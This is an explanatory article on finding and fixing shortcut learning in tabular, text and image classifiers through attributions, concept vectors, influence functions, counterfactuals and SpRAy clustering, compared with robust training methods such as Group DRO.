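# Explanation-based debugging of tabular, text and image classifiers, compared with debugging during training

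## What a bug in a trained classifier is and where it can be fixed

Explanation-based debugging is a way of repairing a trained machine-learning classifier. Someone inspects explanations of the classifier's predictions, works out what it wrongly relies on, and corrects the fault by editing parameters, fixing the training data, adding a penalty or removing an internal feature. In debugging during training, developers try to prevent such faults through the data, loss or regularisation of the first training run, mostly without using explanations.

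A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The input may be a row of a table (a loan applicant's job, salary and age), a text (an e-mail that belongs under work or under personal) or an image (a chest X-ray that may show pneumonia). Write the function as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Given $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss,

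$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $L$ grows as the prediction departs from the label. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Every example carries the same weight, and nothing in the formula depends on why a prediction comes out right.

A classifier can therefore learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. A core feature does bear on the task, as the state of the lung tissue does in pneumonia detection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals, for example by a metal token that appeared on their scans. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, its predictions were fairly good until it was given scans from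 hospitals outside the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. Crowd workers wrote much of the training data and tended to use words such as "never" in the contradictions, so a classifier can do well by spotting negations. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes models trained on sensor readings from a factory, which predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from the production speed and neglected the forces applied to the metal.

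Other papers call a shortcut a spurious feature or a confounder. A classifier that uses a shortcut to get right answers shows Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioners' faces.

A person has to decide which features count as core, because that depends on the task. The survey's running example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The background is a shortcut when the task is to name the type of bird, but it would be the core feature if the task were to name the habitat. Some shortcuts reflect real correlations, such as waterbirds spending their time near water, while others come from how the data was collected, as when only the photographers of waterbirds signed their pictures. Collecting more data from the same source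 removes neither kind. According to the survey, standard training often produces a classifier that relies on the shortcut because the shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature, and because a network with very many parameters can memorise the few training examples on which the shortcut fails.

### Three sources of bugs

In software, a bug is an error in the code. Some machine-learning researchers use the word that way too, while others reserve it for a particularly damaging or baffling test error. The debugging literature has largely adopted a wider definition. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as a contamination of the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a classifier predict wrongly or learn an association that causes errors. Because the definition includes learned associations, a classifier can have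 a bug even when every prediction anyone has checked is correct.

Adebayo and colleagues classify bugs by where the defect is, so that they can test which explanations detect which bugs. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs, the labels or both, for example when all the birds appear against blue sky or a tenth of the labels are wrong. The training procedure itself works correctly. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, for example when a code error resets some of the weights to their initial values. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input at prediction time. The classifier may be sound, but it receives images from a domain it wasn't trained on, or images that were pre-processed differently from the training images.

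The right repair depends on the kind of bug. Reloading a good copy fixes reset weights, and changing the pipeline around the classifier fixes a mismatch in pre-processing. Data contamination is harder to repair because the classifier has learned the defect, and most explanation-based work has addressed this problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 studies on text and language; ten dealt with misleading patterns that occur naturally in the training data, and three with wrong labels that the researchers had injected.

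### How a shortcut passes validation

Suppose a classifier must tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and a watermark appears on most of the smiling faces and few of the others. A group is the set of all examples that share a class label and a shortcut value (here, whether the watermark is present), so there are four groups. Suppose also that a rule labels 1,000 of these images using only the watermark, answering "smiling" whenever it finds one.

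| Group | Images | Correct under the watermark rule | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, no watermark | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Not smiling, watermark | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Smiling, no watermark | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Smiling, watermark | 490 | 490 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%.

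A validation set, the held-out data on which developers compare candidate models, will not expose the watermark rule if the set comes from the same source as the training data. Two hundred new images in the same proportions contain 98, 2, 2 and 98 from the four groups, and the watermark rule gets 196 of them right, again 98%. A second classifier that relies on the mouth and is right 95% of the time in every group gets about 190 right. A developer who keeps the model with the higher validation score will therefore discard the sound one. Enlarging the validation set does not help, because it only makes the 98% estimate more precise.

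Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built several of their image datasets in these proportions, with 800 images for training and 200 for validation. Even a developer who knows about the watermark and has labelled every image by group has only two validation images in each minority group, so the measured accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier whose true accuracy in such a group is 80% will score 100% with probability 0.64 and 0% with probability 0.04.

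Training accuracy is no better a guide. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks until they fitted every group in the training data almost perfectly, then tested them on new data. On Waterbirds, overall test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On natural language inference they were 82.5% and 65.7%. So real networks usually fall somewhere between the pure watermark rule and sound behaviour, and it is hard to tell where from the overall score.

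Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with a toy problem of classifying stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could fit these images equally well by using shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. A test set from the same source cannot distinguish these rules. When they moved the objects to other positions, the accuracy of a standard fully connected network fell to chance, so it had relied on position.

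But someone must already suspect that the classifier relies on position before building such a test, just as someone must know about the watermark before sorting the images into groups. Explanations can raise that suspicion. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) even say in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that standard evaluation cannot easily find bugs of this kind without explanations.

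### Explain, collect feedback, update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define explanation-based human debugging as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback that people give in response to explanations. This definition requires changing the model, not just finding the cause of an error. They describe the process as a three-step loop.

The first step is to explain the classifier's behavior. An attribution scores each input feature, word or pixel by its contribution to a prediction. A counterfactual is a copy of the input changed just enough to change the prediction. An influence function estimates how a prediction or a loss would change if a given training example were removed or reweighted. In a neural network, a concept vector is a direction in the internal activations that represents something a person can name, such as "watermark present". On the watermarked portraits, an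 attribution would ideally give high scores to the corner of the image, and a counterfactual might change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by adding a watermark and leaving the mouth alone.

Next, people respond to what they see. They may mark words as irrelevant, correct a label, or pick out an internal feature that the network should not use. The feedback need not come from the person who trained the model. For example, judging what matters in a medical record usually takes a doctor rather than a developer. After deployment, end users may give the feedback, for instance by correcting both the folder that an e-mail program suggests and the reasons it shows.

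The last step is the update. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish three options: adjust the parameters directly, improve the training data and retrain, or influence the training process itself. They illustrate the whole loop with a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on a text classifier for newsgroup posts. Crowd workers looked at word scores for ten predictions and marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this for three rounds, and the classifier generalised better after each one.

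Some teams run the debugging loop once and others repeat it. *Reveal to Revise* (2023), a procedure for image networks, repeats it until it detects no further weakness. After each correction, it re-evaluates the model on a test set built to contain the unwanted feature. Repeating the loop lets people fix the most serious bug first, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, citing earlier work, warn that a series of fixes can make the classifier worse overall even if each one improves some individual predictions.

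### Where a correction can act

*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022), a review of methods that use explanations to improve models, offers a finer classification. It groups the methods into five categories, according to which part of the training loop they change. The watermark can serve as an example for most of the five.

The first place a developer can fix a bug is the training data, for example by adding smiling faces without watermarks or painting over the corner in every image. This approach can be used with any kind of classifier because it changes only the training set.

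A neural network then turns the input into intermediate features, the activations of its successive layers. A developer can make a correction here by scaling, masking or transforming these activations. If the developer has a concept vector for the watermark, they can remove the activations' component along that vector before the later layers receive them.

The third place to fix a bug is the loss. Training then minimises $L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$. The second term grows with, for example, the attribution that falls on the watermark, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the training labels the developer will give up to reduce that term.

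A closely related place to fix a bug is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the training algorithm moves each parameter. Modifying the gradient changes the training steps without changing the objective. *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2024), lecture slides by a co-author of *Beyond Explaining*, gives two variants: scaling or masking the gradients of intermediate features, or weighting each parameter's gradient by a relevance score for that parameter.

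The last place to intervene is the model itself. *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers* (2024), which restates the scheme, describes this as modifying a model according to the estimated importance of its parameters. Samek's example is pruning a network trained on 1,000 classes by deleting the parts that contribute little to telling cats from dogs, which leaves a small network specialized for that task. This doesn't fix a bug, as the scheme also covers methods meant to improve speed or efficiency. But direct edits to parameters, such as lowering the weight of a word in a simple text classifier, belong in the same category.

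Not every classifier has all five. A decision tree for tabular data has no layers of activations, and its ordinary training has no gradient steps, so a bug can be fixed only in its data or its structure. A deep image network has all five, but few of its millions of parameters mean anything to a person inspecting them.

### Explanations and timing are separate choices

Methods for debugging a classifier differ in two ways: whether explanations guide the fix, and whether the fix acts during first training or afterwards. Post-hoc correction is any change to a classifier that has already been trained, including fine-tuning. Training-time debugging prevents a bug through the data, loss or regularisation of the first training run. Either can be done with or without explanations, and each of the four combinations has at least one established method. Writers on the subject often consider only two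 of them, explanation-based correction after training and robust training without explanations.

Methods for fixing a bug in a classifier can work during or after training, with or without explanations. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use explanations during training, while Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) uses them to correct a trained network. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs no explanations and is normally used from the start of training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain the last layer of a trained network, also without explanations.

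| | During first training | After first training |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanations guide the fix** | Right for the Right Reasons: penalise the gradient of the output with respect to input features that an expert has marked as irrelevant | P-ClArC: project the shortcut's concept vector out of the network's activations |
| **No explanations** | Group DRO: minimise the loss of the worst group in place of the average loss | Last-layer retraining: keep the learned features and refit the final linear layer on balanced data |

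The columns show when each method is usually applied, but several can be used either during training or afterwards. Ross and colleagues penalize explanations while the model first learns, whereas *Reveal to Revise* starts from a trained model that is already biased and offers the same penalty as one of its corrections. Group DRO is usually applied during training, but Delzer and Bender ran it on classifiers that were already biased.

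Retraining on corrected data falls between debugging a finished classifier and debugging during training. Ribeiro and colleagues needed a finished classifier to find out which words it relied on, but they then trained a new one on the cleaned text. A developer who does this has to train twice. Other methods let the developer keep the old model. Delzer and Bender, for example, describe adding counterfactual images to the training set and then either fine-tuning the existing network or starting again from random weights.

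The rows can also overlap. Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require examples labelled by group, and where these labels are missing, Delzer and Bender infer them by clustering attributions. Explanations are then used to find the bug but not to repair it.

If P-ClArC applied to a finished network beats Group DRO trained from scratch, the cause might be the explanations, the timing, or a difference between the networks the two runs produced to begin with. Delzer and Bender address the last two possibilities by starting every method from the same biased classifier.

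## How explanations locate a bug

Every explanation-based repair begins when somebody notices or suspects that a classifier relies on the wrong thing. How much that person must suspect beforehand depends on the kind of explanation. A word score or a counterfactual can reveal a feature that nobody had thought of, while a concept vector only measures reliance on a concept that someone has already named and labelled. The kinds of explanation also suit different bugs; influence functions, for instance, score training examples, so they are better at finding wrong labels than at finding watermarks.

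| Explanation | What goes in | What the method computes | What comes out | Bug it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One input, the network | Slope of the output in each feature | A sensitivity per feature | Sensitivity to an irrelevant feature |
| LIME | One input, predictions on altered copies | A linear model fitted around the input | A weight per word, column or image region | A shortcut in that input |
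| SHAP | One input, background data | Average effect of revealing each feature | Contributions that add up to the prediction | A shortcut or, if applied to the loss, a corrupted column |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | One input, the network's weights and activations | Backward division of the output | A heatmap | A shortcut with a visible location |
| Concept vector | Activations with and without the concept | A direction, then the slope along it | A sensitivity to the concept | Reliance on a suspected shortcut |
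| Influence function | The training set, one test example | Effect of reweighting each training example | A score per training example | Wrong or unusual training labels |
| Counterfactual | One input, often a generative model | The smallest realistic change that flips the prediction | An altered copy | A shortcut, even one spread over the whole input |

### Gradients, LIME and the scoring of words

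The attribution that requires the least computation is the gradient, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ for each input feature $i$, which takes a single backward pass through a neural network. It measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly, which can differ from how much the feature contributed to the current output. For example, if $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both features equal 1, they together produce the whole output, but both gradients are zero because the output is already at its maximum.

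In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues computed gradients for a network that plays the video game Breakout. The high values lay around the ball rather than on it, at the places where the ball's presence would have changed the network's estimates most.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the classifier's internals. Given a text $x$, it makes copies $z$ with some of the words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results:

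$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is still in the copy and 0 if not, $f(z)$ is the predicted probability of the class in question, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $\hat w_i$ is the score of word $i$.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME and tried it on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. The classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) describes a random forest of 500 trees with the same fault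 and 92.4% test accuracy. In its test set, "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the posts but in only two of the Christian ones, so the shortcut helped as much on the test set as on the training set.

Deleting the headers doesn't fix this classifier. According to *Why Should I Trust You?*, it then picks up the names of people who posted often. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that it also picks up punctuation marks, some of which are more frequent in one class only because of how its contributors write. Five of the 15 studies in their survey use 20 Newsgroups because it has so many such faults.

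Text is the easiest kind of data to check this way, because anyone who reads English can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. But a word's effect can depend on the words around it, and a list of scores for single words doesn't show this. The classifier may handle "not bad" correctly, while the linear model, which can only add scores, gives "not" a positive score and "bad" a negative one. A reader who thinks "not" is irrelevant and removes it would damage a sound classifier.

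### SHAP and the columns of a table

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes over a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $f_x(S)$ be the expected output when only the values of the features in the set $S$ are known. Start from the empty set, reveal the features of $x$ one at a time, and credit each feature with the change that its arrival makes. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all $M!$ orderings of the $M$ features:

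$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\Big[f_x(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f_x(P_i^R)\Big],$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in ordering $R$.

A "sickness score" from *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows how SHAP values work. Fever adds 2 points, a cough adds 2, and having both adds another 6. Headache adds nothing, so a patient with all three symptoms scores 10. Compared with a person who has no symptoms, fever contributes 2 if it is added before the cough and 8 if it is added after. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 5. The cough also gets 5, and the headache gets 0. Lundberg and colleagues gave 33 people twelve problems of this kind, and the SHAP values matched their consensus in all twelve.

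The values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They are also consistent: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other features, that feature's value cannot fall. Lundberg and colleagues show that no other additive attribution has both these properties and a third, trivial one (a feature without any effect gets zero). The values take a lot of computation, because $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets. For tree models, they found an exact algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. They estimate that a sampling method would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach acceptable precision on a table with 333 columns.

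A table's columns have names, so a person can ask whether "room number" ought to matter. But correlation between columns makes their contributions hard to measure. To measure a column's contribution, a method has to hide its value, usually by substituting an average or a value from another row. In a medical table, this can produce a patient whose record states anaemia but whose hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) is normal, and the model's output for an impossible patient may mean very little. Filling in a plausible value avoids this problem, but Lundberg and colleagues note that it favours explanations that give importance to columns merely correlated with the one the model uses. A developer who sees importance assigned to a suspicious column therefore still has to find out whether the model uses that column or one correlated with it.

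Averages over the whole table can also hide a fault that affects few rows. In a mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues examined, blood protein had low average importance but a very large effect on some individuals' predicted risk. Plotting one dot per person instead of a bar chart of averages shows such cases. *Explainability in action*, an assessment of explanations for tabular healthcare data, recommends SHAP for auditing tree models when the scores must reconstruct the prediction. It warns that the aggregated scores describe the model and are not evidence about causes or clinical validity.

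#### Monitoring a hospital model

Lundberg and colleagues also used SHAP to divide a model's loss among its features. Their model predicted how long a hospital procedure would take. It outputs a number, so it isn't a classifier, but a classifier's loss can be divided in the same way. They had four years of records from two hospitals, covering 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features each. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if a hospital had deployed it, then divided the squared error for each procedure among the features. A negative value means that the feature made the prediction more accurate.

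Two-thirds of the way through the records, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, the kind of error a code change can introduce. The swap was not visible in the overall loss, but the plot for the room 6 feature clearly shifted upwards from negative values where the swap began.

The method also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. Early in the simulated deployment, the feature for general anaesthesia suddenly began to increase the model's error. Lundberg and colleagues traced this to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, improved the predictions at first but made them worse by the end. The records were correct, but new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

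The room swap and the configuration fault are test-time contamination, so the right repair is to fix the data pipeline and leave the model unchanged, while the drift calls for retraining. A fall in overall accuracy would not have shown which repair was needed. However, the technique requires the true outcome of each case. A hospital knows within hours how long an operation took, but for another model in the paper, which predicts kidney failure within four years, the same plot would lag by up to four years.

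### Relevance propagation and the horse photographs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with a network's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. Suppose neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight between them. Neuron $i$ then receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

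For each $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so the conservation rule holds: the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the pixel relevances sum to the output $f(x)$.

If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, it passes down 2 and 4. If the contributions were 3 and −2, the denominator (their sum) would be 1 and the shares would be 18 and −12. These shares still sum to 6, but both are much larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. Variants of the rule deal with this by adding a small number to the denominator or by treating positive and negative contributions separately.

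A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so nobody can say whether it should count towards "horse". A person has to view the scores as a heatmap and recognise what lies under the bright areas. Conservation helps because the scores of a region can be summed. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this to compare the average positive relevance outside the box around an object with the average inside it. A high outside-to-inside ratio means that the classifier relies on context.

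Their best-known case concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. They compared a fine-tuned neural network with an older type of classifier, which summarises local image features in a Fisher vector. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, from a single online picture archive, and apparently no one had noticed.

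A heatmap that highlights the corner of an image only suggests that the classifier relies on the tag there, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The two edits show that the tag was decisive for that classifier in these images.

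The same classifier identified boats by the water in the lower part of the picture and mistook a shipwreck on land for an aeroplane. The neural network did neither, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs.

Heatmaps work well for a tag because a tag occupies its own part of the image. They help less when the shortcut and the core feature overlap, as with a colour tint that covers a whole tissue sample, because a sound classifier and a faulty one could both produce bright areas on the tissue. Delzer and Bender use a refinement called Concept Relevance Propagation, which sends relevance only through chosen channels of the network. The method assumes that single channels in deep layers represent recognisable concepts.

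### Concept vectors

Concept vectors avoid the problem of location by working on a network's internal activations. Split the network at some layer into a lower part that turns an image into activations $a$ and an upper part $h$ that turns $a$ into the output. Collect activations for images that contain the concept and for images that don't, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector. The network's sensitivity to the concept is

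$$S = \nabla_a h(a) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the output changes when the activations move in the direction of the concept. If $S$ for "smiling" is strongly positive along the watermark's vector, making the watermark more pronounced raises the score for a smile.

Everything depends on whether $v$ really points to the watermark. Delzer and Bender compute it from images of one class only, because across classes the watermark goes together with smiling, and the vector would then be a mixture of the two. In their symmetric datasets this leaves very little to work with, since only eight of the 400 smiling faces in the training set lack a bold watermark. They also test an alternative by Pahde and colleagues that is less sensitive to noise. It divides the covariance between the activations and the concept label $q$ by the variance of the label:

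$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\sigma_q^2}.$$

For a label that is either 0 or 1, this comes to the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it.

The choice of layer also matters, because deeper layers usually separate complex concepts better, while simple ones such as brightness may be clearer in earlier layers. The method needs labelled examples of the concept, so it serves to confirm and measure a problem that is already suspected.

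### Influence functions

Sometimes the fault is in the training examples, and the features of the input don't reveal it. For example, a spam filter may misclassify an e-mail because similar e-mails in the training data have the wrong labels. One could find the examples responsible by deleting each training example in turn and retraining, but that takes as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions estimate the effect of each deletion without retraining.

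Suppose the training loss gives example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero both before and after the change, and a first-order expansion of that condition gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The loss on a test example $t$ therefore changes by about

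$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

A large negative value means that the model would do better on $t$ without $z$, which makes $z$ worth inspecting.

A model with one parameter shows how good the approximation is. Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$ gives the mean, 2, and $H$ is 1. When the 5 is removed, the formula predicts a change of $(2 - 5)/4 = -0.75$, to 1.25, while the true answer is 1. The estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size, even though the 5 is a quarter of the data. The approximation is less reliable for deep networks, because their loss has no single minimum and $H$ is too large to invert directly.

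Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use a spam classifier from 2017 as the example in their survey. Koh and Liang injected wrong labels into its training data and simulated a person correcting them. The method suits this task because a mislabelled e-mail stands out from its neighbours. A shortcut is harder to find this way. Each of the 490 watermarked smiling faces in the earlier example has a correct label, and removing any single one would change almost nothing.

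### Counterfactuals

For an input $x$, a counterfactual method looks for the closest altered copy $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$, and a person checks whether the change affects a core feature, such as the mouth, or a shortcut, such as the watermark. For images, the copy must also look realistic, because noise invisible to people can flip a deep network's prediction, and these adversarial examples don't help a person identify concepts. Delzer and Bender use Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which keeps the image realistic by following gradients through a generative model trained on the same kind of pictures. It takes these gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier, so that the search is less likely to end in an adversarial pattern. It then restricts each counterfactual to a single feature and blocks features it has already changed, so that the next counterfactual has to change a different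 one.

This makes counterfactuals suitable for shortcuts without a location, such as a tint or the size of an object. They also provide a way to measure the fault. Someone who knows the task judges whether the true class has changed in each counterfactual. The share in which it has changed should be close to 1 for a sound classifier, and computing it requires no group labels. However, the method is demanding because the developer has to train a generative model first.

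### From single heatmaps to groups: SpRAy

Apart from concept vectors, all these methods explain one prediction at a time, and a dataset has thousands. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report several ways to save effort. One is to explain only the wrong predictions in the validation set. With the watermark rule from the earlier example, this would mean four images out of 200, all from the minority groups, and any of them might reveal the rule. Another is to explain the model as a whole. One system that did this worked better on conspicuous bugs, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones.

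Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a third way, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person only has to look at a few from each. SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks them all to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and got much the same results with 5 by 5 and 50 by 50.

The next step is to build a similarity graph in which each heatmap is a node. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if either of heatmaps $i$ and $j$ is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Delzer and Bender describe a graded version, in which neighbours get the weight $\exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $h_i$ is heatmap $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

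From the weights comes the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. The matrix $W$ holds the weights, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each node's weights. Its usefulness rests on an identity: for any assignment of numbers $u_i$ to the nodes,

$$u^\top L u = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2.$$

This is zero only if connected nodes have equal numbers. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ therefore equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. Real clusters are rarely completely separate, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap.

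The eigenvectors with the small eigenvalues then serve as coordinates. Heatmaps from the same cluster lie close together in these coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate the clusters, or the analyst can plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and draw the boundaries by hand. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and decides whether they show a valid strategy. If the person names one cluster "watermark", every image in it gets that label. Many correction methods require such group labels.

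For the horses, SpRAy produced four clusters from the Fisher vector classifier: horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, hurdles and other riding equipment, and the tag in wide photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate these groups, because the tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are.

SpRAy also found a previously unknown flaw in the neural network that had seemed sound. Lapuschkin and colleagues had made the images square by extending their border pixels, which usually added a band of plain blue to pictures of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use this band to identify them. The researchers had missed the flaw when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and they looked again only because of the eigengap for "aeroplane".

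### How well SpRAy recovers groups

Labelling every image by a shortcut is harder than knowing that the shortcut exists. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on classifiers with known shortcuts, using five datasets. In Squares, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in tissue samples, and the shortcut is a difference in tint between two hospitals. In Follicles, the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size. The other two datasets consist of celebrity portraits. The task in one is to detect a smile, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut, and the task in the other is to detect blond hair, with gender as the shortcut.

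The symmetric versions have the same group sizes as the earlier watermark example (490, 10, 10 and 490), and the asymmetric versions have 250, 250, 490 and 10. For each group that SpRAy proposed, the table gives the percentage of images with the right shortcut label. A and B are the two classes, and 0 and 1 are the two values of the shortcut.

| Dataset | A, 0 | A, 1 | B, 0 | B, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
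| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1 | 20.0 | 58.3 | 99.4 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | none usable | none usable | none usable | none usable |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | none usable | none usable | 72.7 | 99.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3 | 64.5 | 99.8 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 87.3 | 76.1 | 63.4 | 96.5 |
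| Blond, both versions | none usable | none usable | none usable | none usable |

The labels are nearly perfect for background brightness, but there are none for gender. The figures above 99% in the large groups are less impressive than they look, because putting every image of a class into its majority group would already score 98%. The small groups matter more for repair. Of the 30 non-smiling portraits that SpRAy proposed as the group with an opaque watermark, only six belonged there, and it missed four others that did.

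The poor result is surprising because the method's original success was finding a watermark. But the tag on the horse photographs was either present or absent, whereas here every portrait has a watermark and only its opacity varies. Ten images may also be too few, and too unlike one another, to form a cluster. SpRAy sometimes found other patterns. It grouped Camelyon17 samples by a black bar across some of the images, and the portraits of blond and non-blond people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for tint and gender, but a developer looking for unknown bugs might well find these patterns useful.

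These results also took a lot of searching through settings. The choice of layer for the heatmaps made the largest difference. For Squares, an early layer gave clearer clusters than the one before the output, while late layers were better for most of the others. Heatmaps that looked convincing did not reliably give good clusters. Delzer and Bender could tell when a setting had worked because they knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge would have arrived at the same labels.

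### Automating the search

A person still has to draw the boundaries of clusters and judge whether a feature is legitimate. Delzer and Bender tried to automate the first task with four standard clustering algorithms, but the labels were almost never usable, though DBSCAN occasionally gave acceptable ones. They suspect that the algorithms fail when group sizes are as unequal as 490 and 10. All the SpRAy labels in the table come from clusters that Delzer and Bender outlined by hand on a plot.

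*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) automates the second part for text with a program called TOKI. For a correct prediction, TOKI extracts the words that contributed most according to an explanation method such as LIME, then checks whether they are related in meaning to the predicted class. It measures relatedness with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Comparing words only with the class itself would miss some legitimate ones. For example, "extension" is not close to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is close to "computer". TOKI therefore first identifies keywords for the class, then compares the remaining words with those keywords.

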